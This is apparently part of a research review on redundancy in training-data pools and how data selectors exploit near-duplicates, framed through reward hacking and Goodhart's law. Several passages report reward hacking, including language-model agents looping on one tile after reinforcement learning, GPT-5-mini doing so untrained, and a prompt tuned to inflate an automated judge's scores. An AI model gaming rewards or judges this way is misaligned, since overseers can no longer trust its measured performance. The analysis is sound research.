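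Filtered collections still contain many near-duplicates. *CMASS* (2026) checked ClimbMix, a set of 553 million filtered web documents, for duplicates using MinHash and then an exact comparison of each candidate pair. It found that 39.6% of documents had at least one duplicate, but only 3.0% had an exact one. The largest groups of exact copies were mostly failed extractions and boilerplate, including 6,377 copies of a research portal's widget with the title missing and 3,424 pages that contained only the word "Cats".

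A loss reward is the most likely to favour such pages. Suppose a model has learned exactly how often each document occurs in ClimbMix. It gives the "Cats" page a probability of 3,424 in 553 million, for a total loss of 12.0. The page has about two tokens, counting the marker at its end, so the loss is about 6 per token. The widget's total loss is similar, at 11.4, but spread over about 20 tokens, so its loss is less than 0.6 per token.

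The reward for long boilerplate fades once the model has memorised it, but the reward for one-word pages can last because nothing on the page helps the model predict the word. Choosing "Cats" very often would make it more common in training and lower its loss, but the selector could rotate among other one-word pages, such as "vegan", "dogs" and "colors", which also have more than 1,000 copies each. A simple defence is to set a minimum length, as RefinedGAW does by keeping only texts of more than 300 characters.

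Anyone can publish a web page, so outsiders can add as many copies as they like.

### Source code

Code spreads between projects through forks, which are copies of whole projects, and through vendored files, which are copied from one project into another. *Beyond Dependencies* (2024) searched nearly 108 million open-source projects, leaving out forks, and found that 6.9% of distinct files had spread to other projects, each to 24 projects on average. It counted about 24 billion copies alongside 16 billion distinct files, so a pool that kept every project's copy would be roughly 60% repeats. These copies are identical, so hashing can remove them.

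Past versions of the same file are harder to remove. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) measured them in a random sample of 306 public repositories and in 25 mature ones. A typical history contained 19 times as much text as the current code, and a mature one contained 89 times as much. Hashing removed almost nothing, because every edit changes the hash. MinHash left about twice as much text as the current code at a similarity threshold of 0.7, and 4.4 to 5.8 times as much at 0.9.

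In the typical repository, only 8.7% of the bytes in a changed file were new. Even this figure can include text copied from elsewhere, because Chopra compared each change only with earlier code in the same repository. In two of the mature repositories, the change with the most "new" text was a vendored copy of other software. A novelty reward based only on comparisons within a repository would also reward such copies.

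An alignment reward is the main danger here. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real bugs, and Chopra found that a typical fix survived in 18 later versions of the files it changed. If the validation set contains such fixes, those later versions contain the answers and may produce similar gradients, although the match is imperfect because a fix is a small part of a file. MinHash doesn't solve this, because the one version it keeps from each group of near-duplicates may include the fix. Even a validation-gain reward would favour the first copy of the answer.

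Old versions of a file are useful for training a model to learn how programmers edit code, because it needs the text before and after each change. But for a model that trains on whole files, thirty versions of one file are mostly repetition, and anyone can add more repetition by copying a public project.

### Driving and robot logs

Driving data repeats most when the car stands still. *BLUE* (2026) treats neighbouring frames as redundant if a model's internal representations of them have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. It keeps about $\sqrt{L}$ frames from a run of $L$ such frames, so a minute at a red light, recorded at ten frames a second, shrinks from 600 frames to 25. This method removed about 15% of the training frames.

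That figure covers only stretches in which almost nothing changes. *Are All Data Necessary?* (2025) removed up to 40% of nuPlan, a large driving dataset, without making the trained model worse. This measures redundancy only indirectly, because some of the discarded data may have looked different from the rest but taught the model nothing it needed.

Cameras and laser scanners also capture some of the same information, and *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* notes that engineers want some of this overlap as a safety check. A filter that compares successive frames from one camera will miss the overlap between sensors.

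A reward for uncertainty is the most likely to fail on driving logs. If a lorry has overturned across the road, the model may be unsure about every frame that shows it. Training on a few of those frames should lower the reward for the rest, although an entropy reward can stay high if fog or glare hides the lorry. Outsiders can rarely add data to a company's driving logs.

Searches found no comparable rate for robot logs. A robot arm that practises one grasp under a fixed camera probably produces near-duplicates within each attempt and between attempts. Thinning neighbouring frames would remove only the near-duplicates within an attempt.

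### Templated and machine-generated text

Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, studied a pipeline in which language models extracted facts from 167,034 patient narratives. They traced each of the 2.51 billion tokens the pipeline produced to its origin. Only 10.9% of the output was unique content, 79.4% was redundant, and the rest was identifiers and similar material.

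Most of the redundancy came from pasting each patient's story into every record about that patient, an average of 42.8 times. In one representative record, two copies of the story made up 72% of the text, while the extracted fact made up 0.3%. Hashing whole records doesn't detect this repetition because each record contains a different fact. The models also repeated their own sentences across patients, usually word for word. In a sample of the generated text, exact matching classed 57.8% of strings as unique, and near-duplicate matching lowered this only to 56.3%.

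Duplication depends more on how the pipeline is designed than on whether it uses a language model. One part of the same system wrote a single summary for each patient without pasting in the story, and 0.0005% of its tokens were duplicates.

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, people who run agents can add text in bulk. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) used hashing and found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates. Seven templates accounted for 16.1% of all messages.

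A fixed quality score is probably the easiest reward to exploit in text like this, because a classifier that scores a template highly will score every copy highly, however well the model has already learned it. A difficulty reward could also favor redundant data in the clinical corpus. The longest and most complex cases generate the most records, so the cases that are hardest to learn may also have the most copies.

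### Clinical and other institutional records

Doctors often begin a note by copying the previous one. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) lists templates, copying and pasting, and carrying old notes forward as causes of repetition. Recent duplication rates for real notes are hard to find. In an older study, *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021), Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues trained language models on American and British hospital records and estimated that clinical text is about 1.5 to 3 times less efficient than general text at conveying information. Routine phrasing also makes text less efficient, so this estimate isn't a duplication rate.

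On clinical notes, uncertainty rewards like the one in RADS are the most exposed. A patient with an unclear diagnosis may have a new note every day with most of the text unchanged, so a selector can earn the reward repeatedly for nearly the same text. A filter that compares whole notes can also miss a paragraph copied into a longer note.

Scanned books are exposed in a different way because some of their repeated text contains scanning errors. *Institutional Books* (2026) compared paragraph fingerprints and found duplicates in 56.8% of books. Most groups of duplicates were small, but 85 had more than 1,000 members. The largest came from notices about library fines and from badly scanned tables. Because scanning errors are hard to predict, a selector rewarded for high loss could keep choosing the tables.

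Curated historical texts contain far fewer copies. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish writing from before 1918, MinHash removed only 0.225% of the text. But MinHash compares whole documents, so it misses some overlap. After it was applied, about 6% of a sample of 2,944 documents still had at least half their content in the training set.

Public comments to government agencies are much more open to outsiders. When a US agency proposes a rule, campaign groups often give supporters a letter to submit, with or without small changes. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) used MinHash with an exact check on 6,513 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and found that 34.3% belonged to groups of near-identical texts, the largest with 608 letters. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), 475 of 1,260 comments on another proposal matched one of nine templates in their first 500 characters, a test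 that would miss letters with a new opening.

According to *DOCKET* (2026), a 2017 proceeding on internet regulation drew 25 million comments, many of them from mass campaigns. If a third of the comments in a dataset are campaign letters, about a third of a validation set drawn from it at random will be too. An alignment reward will then favour more of the same letters.

### Logs of user requests

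People who use chatbots ask many of the same questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) analysed 197,217 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. Deduplication removed an average of 20.1% of them, and 26.5% in the worst month. In January, 7.3% of December's requests appeared again word for word.

Automated requests can swamp logs such as WildChat, which collects conversations from a free chatbot service. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) counted common seven-word phrases in WildChat and found one template in as many as 81,196 conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traced huge spikes in a later version to templated requests for tasks such as translation, and excluded all data from September 2024 onwards. These users were probably automating their work, but someone trying to influence a selector could flood the log in the same way.

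*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removed exact copies from the same version, which cut the number of conversations by 10%. After further steps, including a restriction to English, it dropped every conversation whose opening message contained a seven-word phrase found more than 100 times. This removed 76% of the remaining conversations, leaving 247,830 of 1,016,665.

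The 76% figure overstates the redundancy. The filter removed every conversation in a group instead of keeping one, and a common phrase is more likely to pass 100 uses in a larger log. Two translation requests can also share the same instructions but contain different passages, and a model may learn from both. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a less strict rule, keeping up to five requests with the same first 100 characters.

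Another reason long conversations contain repeated text is that many programs resend the whole conversation with each new message. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured 80.3% exact redundancy in data of this kind.

An alignment reward is again the most likely to fail, because popular requests turn up in both the pool and the validation set. An experiment in The Leaderboard Illusion suggests how this could mislead an engineer, although no selector chose the data. The experiment compared three copies of a model trained on different amounts of Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a test made of Arena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broader test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. A selector with a validation set of Arena requests would have seemed very successful.

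### Why CIFAR and ImageNet understate the risk

Many of the reported results for Data Agent and RL-Selector come from CIFAR and ImageNet, which contain few copies. Most measurements of these copies are several years old. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) compared images by their neural network features and checked the closest pairs by eye. They found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates, mostly in the training sets. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) used a looser rule, counting any two pictures of the same object in the same pose, and found about 8% for CIFAR-10.

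Both studies looked for copies of test images, which can inflate a model's measured accuracy. Barz and Denzler did not search for duplicates within the training set, from which a selector picks.

*Déjà Vu* (2018) searched for duplicates within whole collections by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours. It found about 1% duplicates in ImageNet-1k, 10.4% in the larger, less curated ImageNet-22k, and 9.5% in Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR came. The benchmarks therefore have lower duplicate rates than the kind of data an engineer would collect from the web.

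If deduplication would remove a share $d$ of a pool and a selector takes a share $b$, surplus copies can fill at most $d/b$ of its picks. With 1% duplicates and Data Agent's 60% budget on ImageNet-1k, the limit is 1.7%. For the Olmo web pool before deduplication, $d$ is about 75%, so the formula sets no limit.

ImageNet has few copies, but they are unusually bad ones. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) found 5,836 training images with pixel-for-pixel copies, about 0.5% of the set. Nearly all the copies had conflicting labels, so a loss reward can keep favouring these images throughout training, though there are too few of them to have much effect on overall accuracy.

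### Ranking the sources

The order of the rows and the entries in italics are judgements. The rates come from different methods, so small differences between rows mean little. Both columns about scores are entirely in italics because the studies above measured copies but didn't test how a learned selector scores them.

User requests are the most exposed source because they plausibly meet all five conditions. Driving video ranks lower mainly because outsiders can't easily add to it. In a closed pool it might well rank first, since almost every frame has near-duplicates and the most uncertain frames tend to occur together.

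| Source | Many near-duplicates | Copies score highly | Scores stay high | Measure misses copies | Outsiders can add more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User requests | 20% removed from Chatbot Arena | *Yes, for alignment* | *Yes, if the validation set is fixed* | *Often, if templates vary* | One template in 81,196 conversations |
| 2. Crawled web | 75% removed | *Yes, for loss* | *On very short or garbled pages* | 39.6% have a duplicate, 3.0% an exact one | *Yes, easily* |
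| 3. Code histories | 19 times the current code | *Yes, for alignment* | *Partly* | Hashing removes almost none | *Yes, easily* |
| 4. Machine-generated text | 79% of tokens in one clinical corpus | *Yes, for quality scores* | *Yes* | *Yes, if it hashes whole records* | *On open platforms* |
| 5. Public comments | 34% in near-identical groups | *Yes, for alignment* | *Partly* | *If letters are reworded* | One campaign of 608 letters |
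| 6. Driving and robot video | 15% of driving frames removed; *robot logs probably similar* | *Yes, for uncertainty* | *If the view is obscured* | *Hashing misses nearly all* | *Rarely* |
| 7. Clinical notes | *Probably many* | *Yes, for uncertainty* | *Partly* | *Often, for copied paragraphs* | *Rarely* |
| 8. Scanned books | Duplicate paragraphs in 57% of books | *Yes, for loss* | *On badly scanned tables* | *Often, for partial overlap* | *Rarely* |
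| 9. Image benchmarks | About 1% of ImageNet-1k | *Yes, for loss* | *If labels conflict* | *Sometimes* | *No* |

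## How the failure relates to reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking occurs when a system scores highly on a proxy reward but fails at the goal the proxy stands for. Goodhart's law is the broader tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises it. A selector that fills its budget with near-duplicates seems to fit both descriptions, but the formal definitions are stricter and don't always agree.

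### Two policies in opposite order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions by how they rank policies. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the total rewards that policy $\pi$ can expect under each. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

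If $J_1$ is the proxy and $J_2$ the true reward, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

An example with three images shows that a summed reward is hackable. Suppose a selector can pick two images. Training on image $a$ alone is worth 1 point, training on its copy $a'$ alone is also worth 1 point, and training on an unrelated image $b$ alone is worth 0.9.

| Policy | Summed reward | Training value |
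|---|---|---|
| Choose $a$ and $b$ | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Choose $a$ and $a'$ | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3, but whose proxy reward is 1 for each room. The robot gets more proxy reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen has a higher true reward than the other two combined. The error here is in the rewards for individual rooms, whereas in the image example the individual rewards are correct and the error comes only from adding them.

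But almost every proxy fails this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The same holds among policies whose proxy reward is close to the best possible. The validation-loss reward of Jha and colleagues is therefore hackable unless their small model ranks all selections exactly as the large one does. For a finite set of policies, an imperfect but unhackable reward always exists (barring trivial cases), but the proof constructs it from the true reward, which the engineer doesn't have.

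Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice. They suggest counting only reversals in which the true reward changes by more than some minimum. The image example would still count because the second policy loses almost half the value.

### Which Goodhart variants fit

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising a measure can break its link to a goal. All four can occur in data selection, but one best explains the redundancy problem.

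*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a score equals the true value plus a random error, the items with the highest scores tend to have errors that raise their scores, so they are worth less than their scores suggest. This happens even without copies, but copies make it worse because they share their errors. Suppose a pool has 100 clusters of 100 copies, all equally useful, and the scores differ only by error. A selector that takes the top 100 items gets 100 copies from a single cluster. If the 10,000 items were all different, choosing by pure noise would do no harm.

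*Extremal* Goodhart, in which a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails at extreme values, is the best match for the failure. One cause is a simple formula that works well over the observed range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a low-degree polynomial whose missing terms are small until selection moves into a region where they matter. A summed reward is a formula of this kind because it includes each item's own value but leaves out the terms for overlap, which are close to zero in most sets.

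In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the measure changes its relationship to the goal. For instance, someone who chooses windmill sites by wind speed may build so many in one place that they slow the wind. Similarly, training on a few foggy frames lowers the value of the rest, but scores computed before the round stay the same.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a story in which the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A proposer that rewrites one task to earn its reward again does much the same, but a selector that picks from a stored pool can't create new examples. In another form, an outsider who knows the measure exploits it, for example by flooding a request log with text that the selector will favour. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao,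 Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the term for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. A selector that chooses copies doesn't do this, because it leaves the scoring alone.

### One cluster in a pool of 10,000

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 items, of which 100 are copies of one another. Each copy scores 1, and the scores of the other 9,900 items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each item's score equals its value alone. The different items don't overlap, but once one copy is selected, the others add nothing.

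An engineer who wants to check the summed reward might draw random sets of 100 items and compare each set's reward with its training value. A random set contains one copy on average, and fewer than one set in ten million contains ten or more. The reward averages 50.5 and the training value 50.1, and their correlation is about 0.97, so the reward looks like an excellent proxy for training value.

The set of all 100 copies earns the highest reward, 100, but its value is only 1. The best set has one copy and the 99 highest-scoring other items, and its reward and value are both about 99.5. Random checks are unlikely to reveal this problem because they almost never include a set like the one that optimisation finds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point about extremal Goodhart in general, saying that typical outputs avoid it but optimising too hard produces atypical ones.

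This pool is also an example of reward hacking under another definition. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. It calls the proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. With random selection as the base policy, the correlation is high, and the true reward falls from 50.1 under random selection to 1 under the policy that maximises the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

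The foggy-night pool doesn't meet this definition, because reward and value are negatively correlated across random sets. Half the pool's frames show the foggy scene, so a random set of 200 contains about 100 of them. Sets with more foggy frames earn more reward but have less value. By this definition the summed reward is a bad target for that pool, and checking a few random sets would have shown this.

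### Why optimisation helps first and hurts later

Mild selection works well in the pool of 10,000. Suppose the selector draws its 100 items at random from the highest-scoring part of the pool. The table shows the expected results as that part shrinks.

| Part of the pool | Copies chosen | Summed reward | Training value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| Top 50% | 2 | 75.7 | 74.6 |
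| Top 20% | 5 | 90.9 | 86.9 |
| Top 10% | 10 | 95.9 | 86.9 |
| Top 5% | 20 | 98.4 | 79.4 |
| Top 2% | 50 | 99.7 | 50.7 |
| Top 1% | 100 | 100.0 | 1.0 |

The value peaks at about 88, when the selector draws from the top 14%. When it draws from the top 2%, the reward is almost twice that of random selection, but the value is about the same as random selection's.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this pattern with geometry. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then fill a solid with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction of steepest increase. Training on the proxy goes roughly like this:

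1. The policy starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, both rewards rise.
2. The policy reaches a side of the solid, can't continue straight on, and slides along the side in whichever direction still raises the proxy.
3. The new direction may point away from the true reward, which then falls while the proxy keeps rising.
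4. Each further side changes the direction again, and the proxy rises more slowly after each turn. The slower it rises, the greater the risk that the true reward is falling.

Roughly the same thing happens in data selection. At first the selector gains reward by replacing poor items with good ones, which also raises the value. Once few poor items remain, it can gain more reward only by replacing good items with copies. Between the top 10% and the top 1%, the reward rises by 4 points and the value falls by 86.

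A decline isn't inevitable. Karwowski and colleagues ran simulations in small artificial environments with many different pairs of rewards, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. They also derived a rule that stops training when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in the policy drops below a threshold. The threshold depends on the largest plausible angle between the two rewards, which has to be estimated. The rule prevented every such decline in their tests, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. For selectors, the table suggests that a flattening reward is a useful warning sign, because the reward has nearly stopped rising by the time the value collapses.

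### How large the errors can get

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) attributes the severity of the damage to the distribution of the proxy's errors. It models the proxy as the goal plus an error and examines what happens to the goal when only the options with the highest proxy values are kept. Its main results assume that the error is independent of the goal.

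If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the measure stays useful for a long time, and its correlation with the goal among the top options fades extremely slowly. If the goal is bounded and the error has an exponential distribution, the expected goal rises to a plateau, after which stricter selection neither helps nor hurts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law. The strong form appears when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not extremely rare. With a bounded goal and a power-law error, stricter selection first raises the expected goal and then lowers it, eventually back to the level of no selection, because enormous errors produce the very highest measures.

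A high overall correlation gives only limited protection. One estimate is that even at a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive.

The error in a summed reward is the extra reward given for overlap, so it depends on cluster size. Cluster sizes in real pools can be very uneven. LAION, for example, contains 307,000 European Union flags. But the selection budget limits the error. With 100 picks that score at most 1 each, the error can't exceed 99 points.

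The pool of 10,000 shows that a collapse doesn't require a heavy tail. Large errors are extremely rare in its random sets, but the error depends on the goal, since the sets with the greatest excess have the least value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case of such dependence. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the expected goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory that doesn't assume independence, which suits data selection better.

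### Reward hacking without training

Some researchers apply the term "reward hacking" even when no model is being trained. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study best-of-*n* sampling, in which a program draws *n* answers from a language model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. They compare the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Under their assumptions, as *n* grows, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. They use "reward hacking" for the case where it rises and then falls.

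*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimising a score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and editing its prompt. All three can exploit the same faulty scorer. In one case, a revised prompt raised an automated judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

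Wahi also works through an artificial example with five possible outputs. One faulty scorer gives its highest scores to two rare, poor outputs. With this scorer, the true reward under best-of-*n* rises from 0.31 to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as *n* grows. Another scorer overrates an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start. The 10,000-item pool and the driving pool differ in the same way. The 100 copies in the 10,000-item pool are rare, so mild selection helps before strong selection hurts. Foggy frames make up half of the driving pool, so favouring high scores does damage immediately.

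### The boat that circled for points

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of reward hacking. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire and crashed into others, but it scored 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) notes that extra rewards for intermediate steps, such as hitting targets, can change the best policy unless they are potential-based.

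Like the boat, a selector that picks redundant data is rewarded repeatedly for something that contributes little or nothing to the goal after the first time. In both cases, the total reward is a sum of separate rewards, none of which depends on whether the agent has made progress since the last one.

But the boat hits the same three targets, so its designers could end the loop by rewarding each target only once. Many data selectors already reward each item only once, but they can still earn reward from redundant data because each near-duplicate counts as a new item. An engineer has to decide which items count as the same before the reward can treat them as repeats. The boat's targets also reappear for as long as the game lasts, while a cluster of near-duplicates in a stored pool runs out. A proposer that can always write another version of a task is more like the boat in this respect.

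*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) repeated a simplified boat race with language models as the agents. The agent moves on a small grid, earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and is supposed to complete laps. Before training, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did badly and showed no such gap between points and progress. After reinforcement learning, they stepped back and forth over one arrow tile. The two larger models earned about 22 points while their hidden progress score ended near zero, compared with a possible 50 or so. Training produced the exploit in these models, but GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, fell into a similar loop without any training on the task.

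### Is this just a badly specified reward?

A sceptic could object that reward hacking isn't needed to explain this failure. A greedy rule that takes the top *k* examples by the same formula chooses the same copies, as BALD did on Repeated MNIST, even though it has no policy and learns nothing. On this view, the engineer wrote the wrong formula and needs to write a better one.

The objection is right about the remedy, but a reward can be both misspecified and hacked. OpenAI, for example, presents its boat as a case of a misspecified reward function. Skalse and colleagues count any search process that tends to find policies with a higher proxy reward as optimisation. Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional and extremal variants require only that someone keep the items above a threshold, and Khalaf and colleagues use "reward hacking" for a program that picks the best of *n* answers. The greedy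 rule also hacks its reward in this broad sense. The objection holds only if "reward hacking" means an exploit that an agent has learned.

Learning adds risks that a greedy rule doesn't have. One is that a learned policy can find high-reward copies without scoring every candidate. A greedy rule needs all those scores, which is impractical if they are available only after training, as in Actor-Curator. A learned policy can sample part of the pool, learn which kinds of example earn the most reward, and then look for them throughout the pool.

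A learned policy also generalises to copies it hasn't seen. If foggy frames have earned high rewards, it will favour next month's foggy frames before anyone has computed a reward for them. A greedy loss-based rule would instead score the new frames with the current model, which may have learned to handle fog by then. Close copies require hardly any generalisation because their inputs are nearly the same. It's less clear how far a learned preference extends to repeats that look different. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that a tendency to hack spread from one coding problem to others much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models.

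Greedy rules and learned policies also respond differently to penalties. A greedy rule will take reworded copies if a penalty misses them, but it doesn't change with experience. A learned policy can adapt each time the engineer repairs the reward. Wahi calls this co-adaptation and distinguishes it from both simple selection and learning against a fixed scorer. A policy can also drift toward repetition that a fixed penalty misses. In R-Zero, the proposer's repetition penalty kept falling while other measures of repetition rose. This doesn't always happen, and in *CompassPlay* a novelty factor kept copying below 0.5%. Both examples are proposers, however, and a selector with a stored pool can't write new tasks that the penalty misses.

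An engineer can measure how much learning contributes to the failure by comparing the trained selector with top-*k* selection on the exact reward, if there is enough compute to calculate that reward for the whole pool. If both choose about the same number of surplus copies, the reward formula is enough to explain the failure. If the trained selector chooses more, it has learned something that the formula doesn't account for. It could choose fewer if it follows the reward only roughly.
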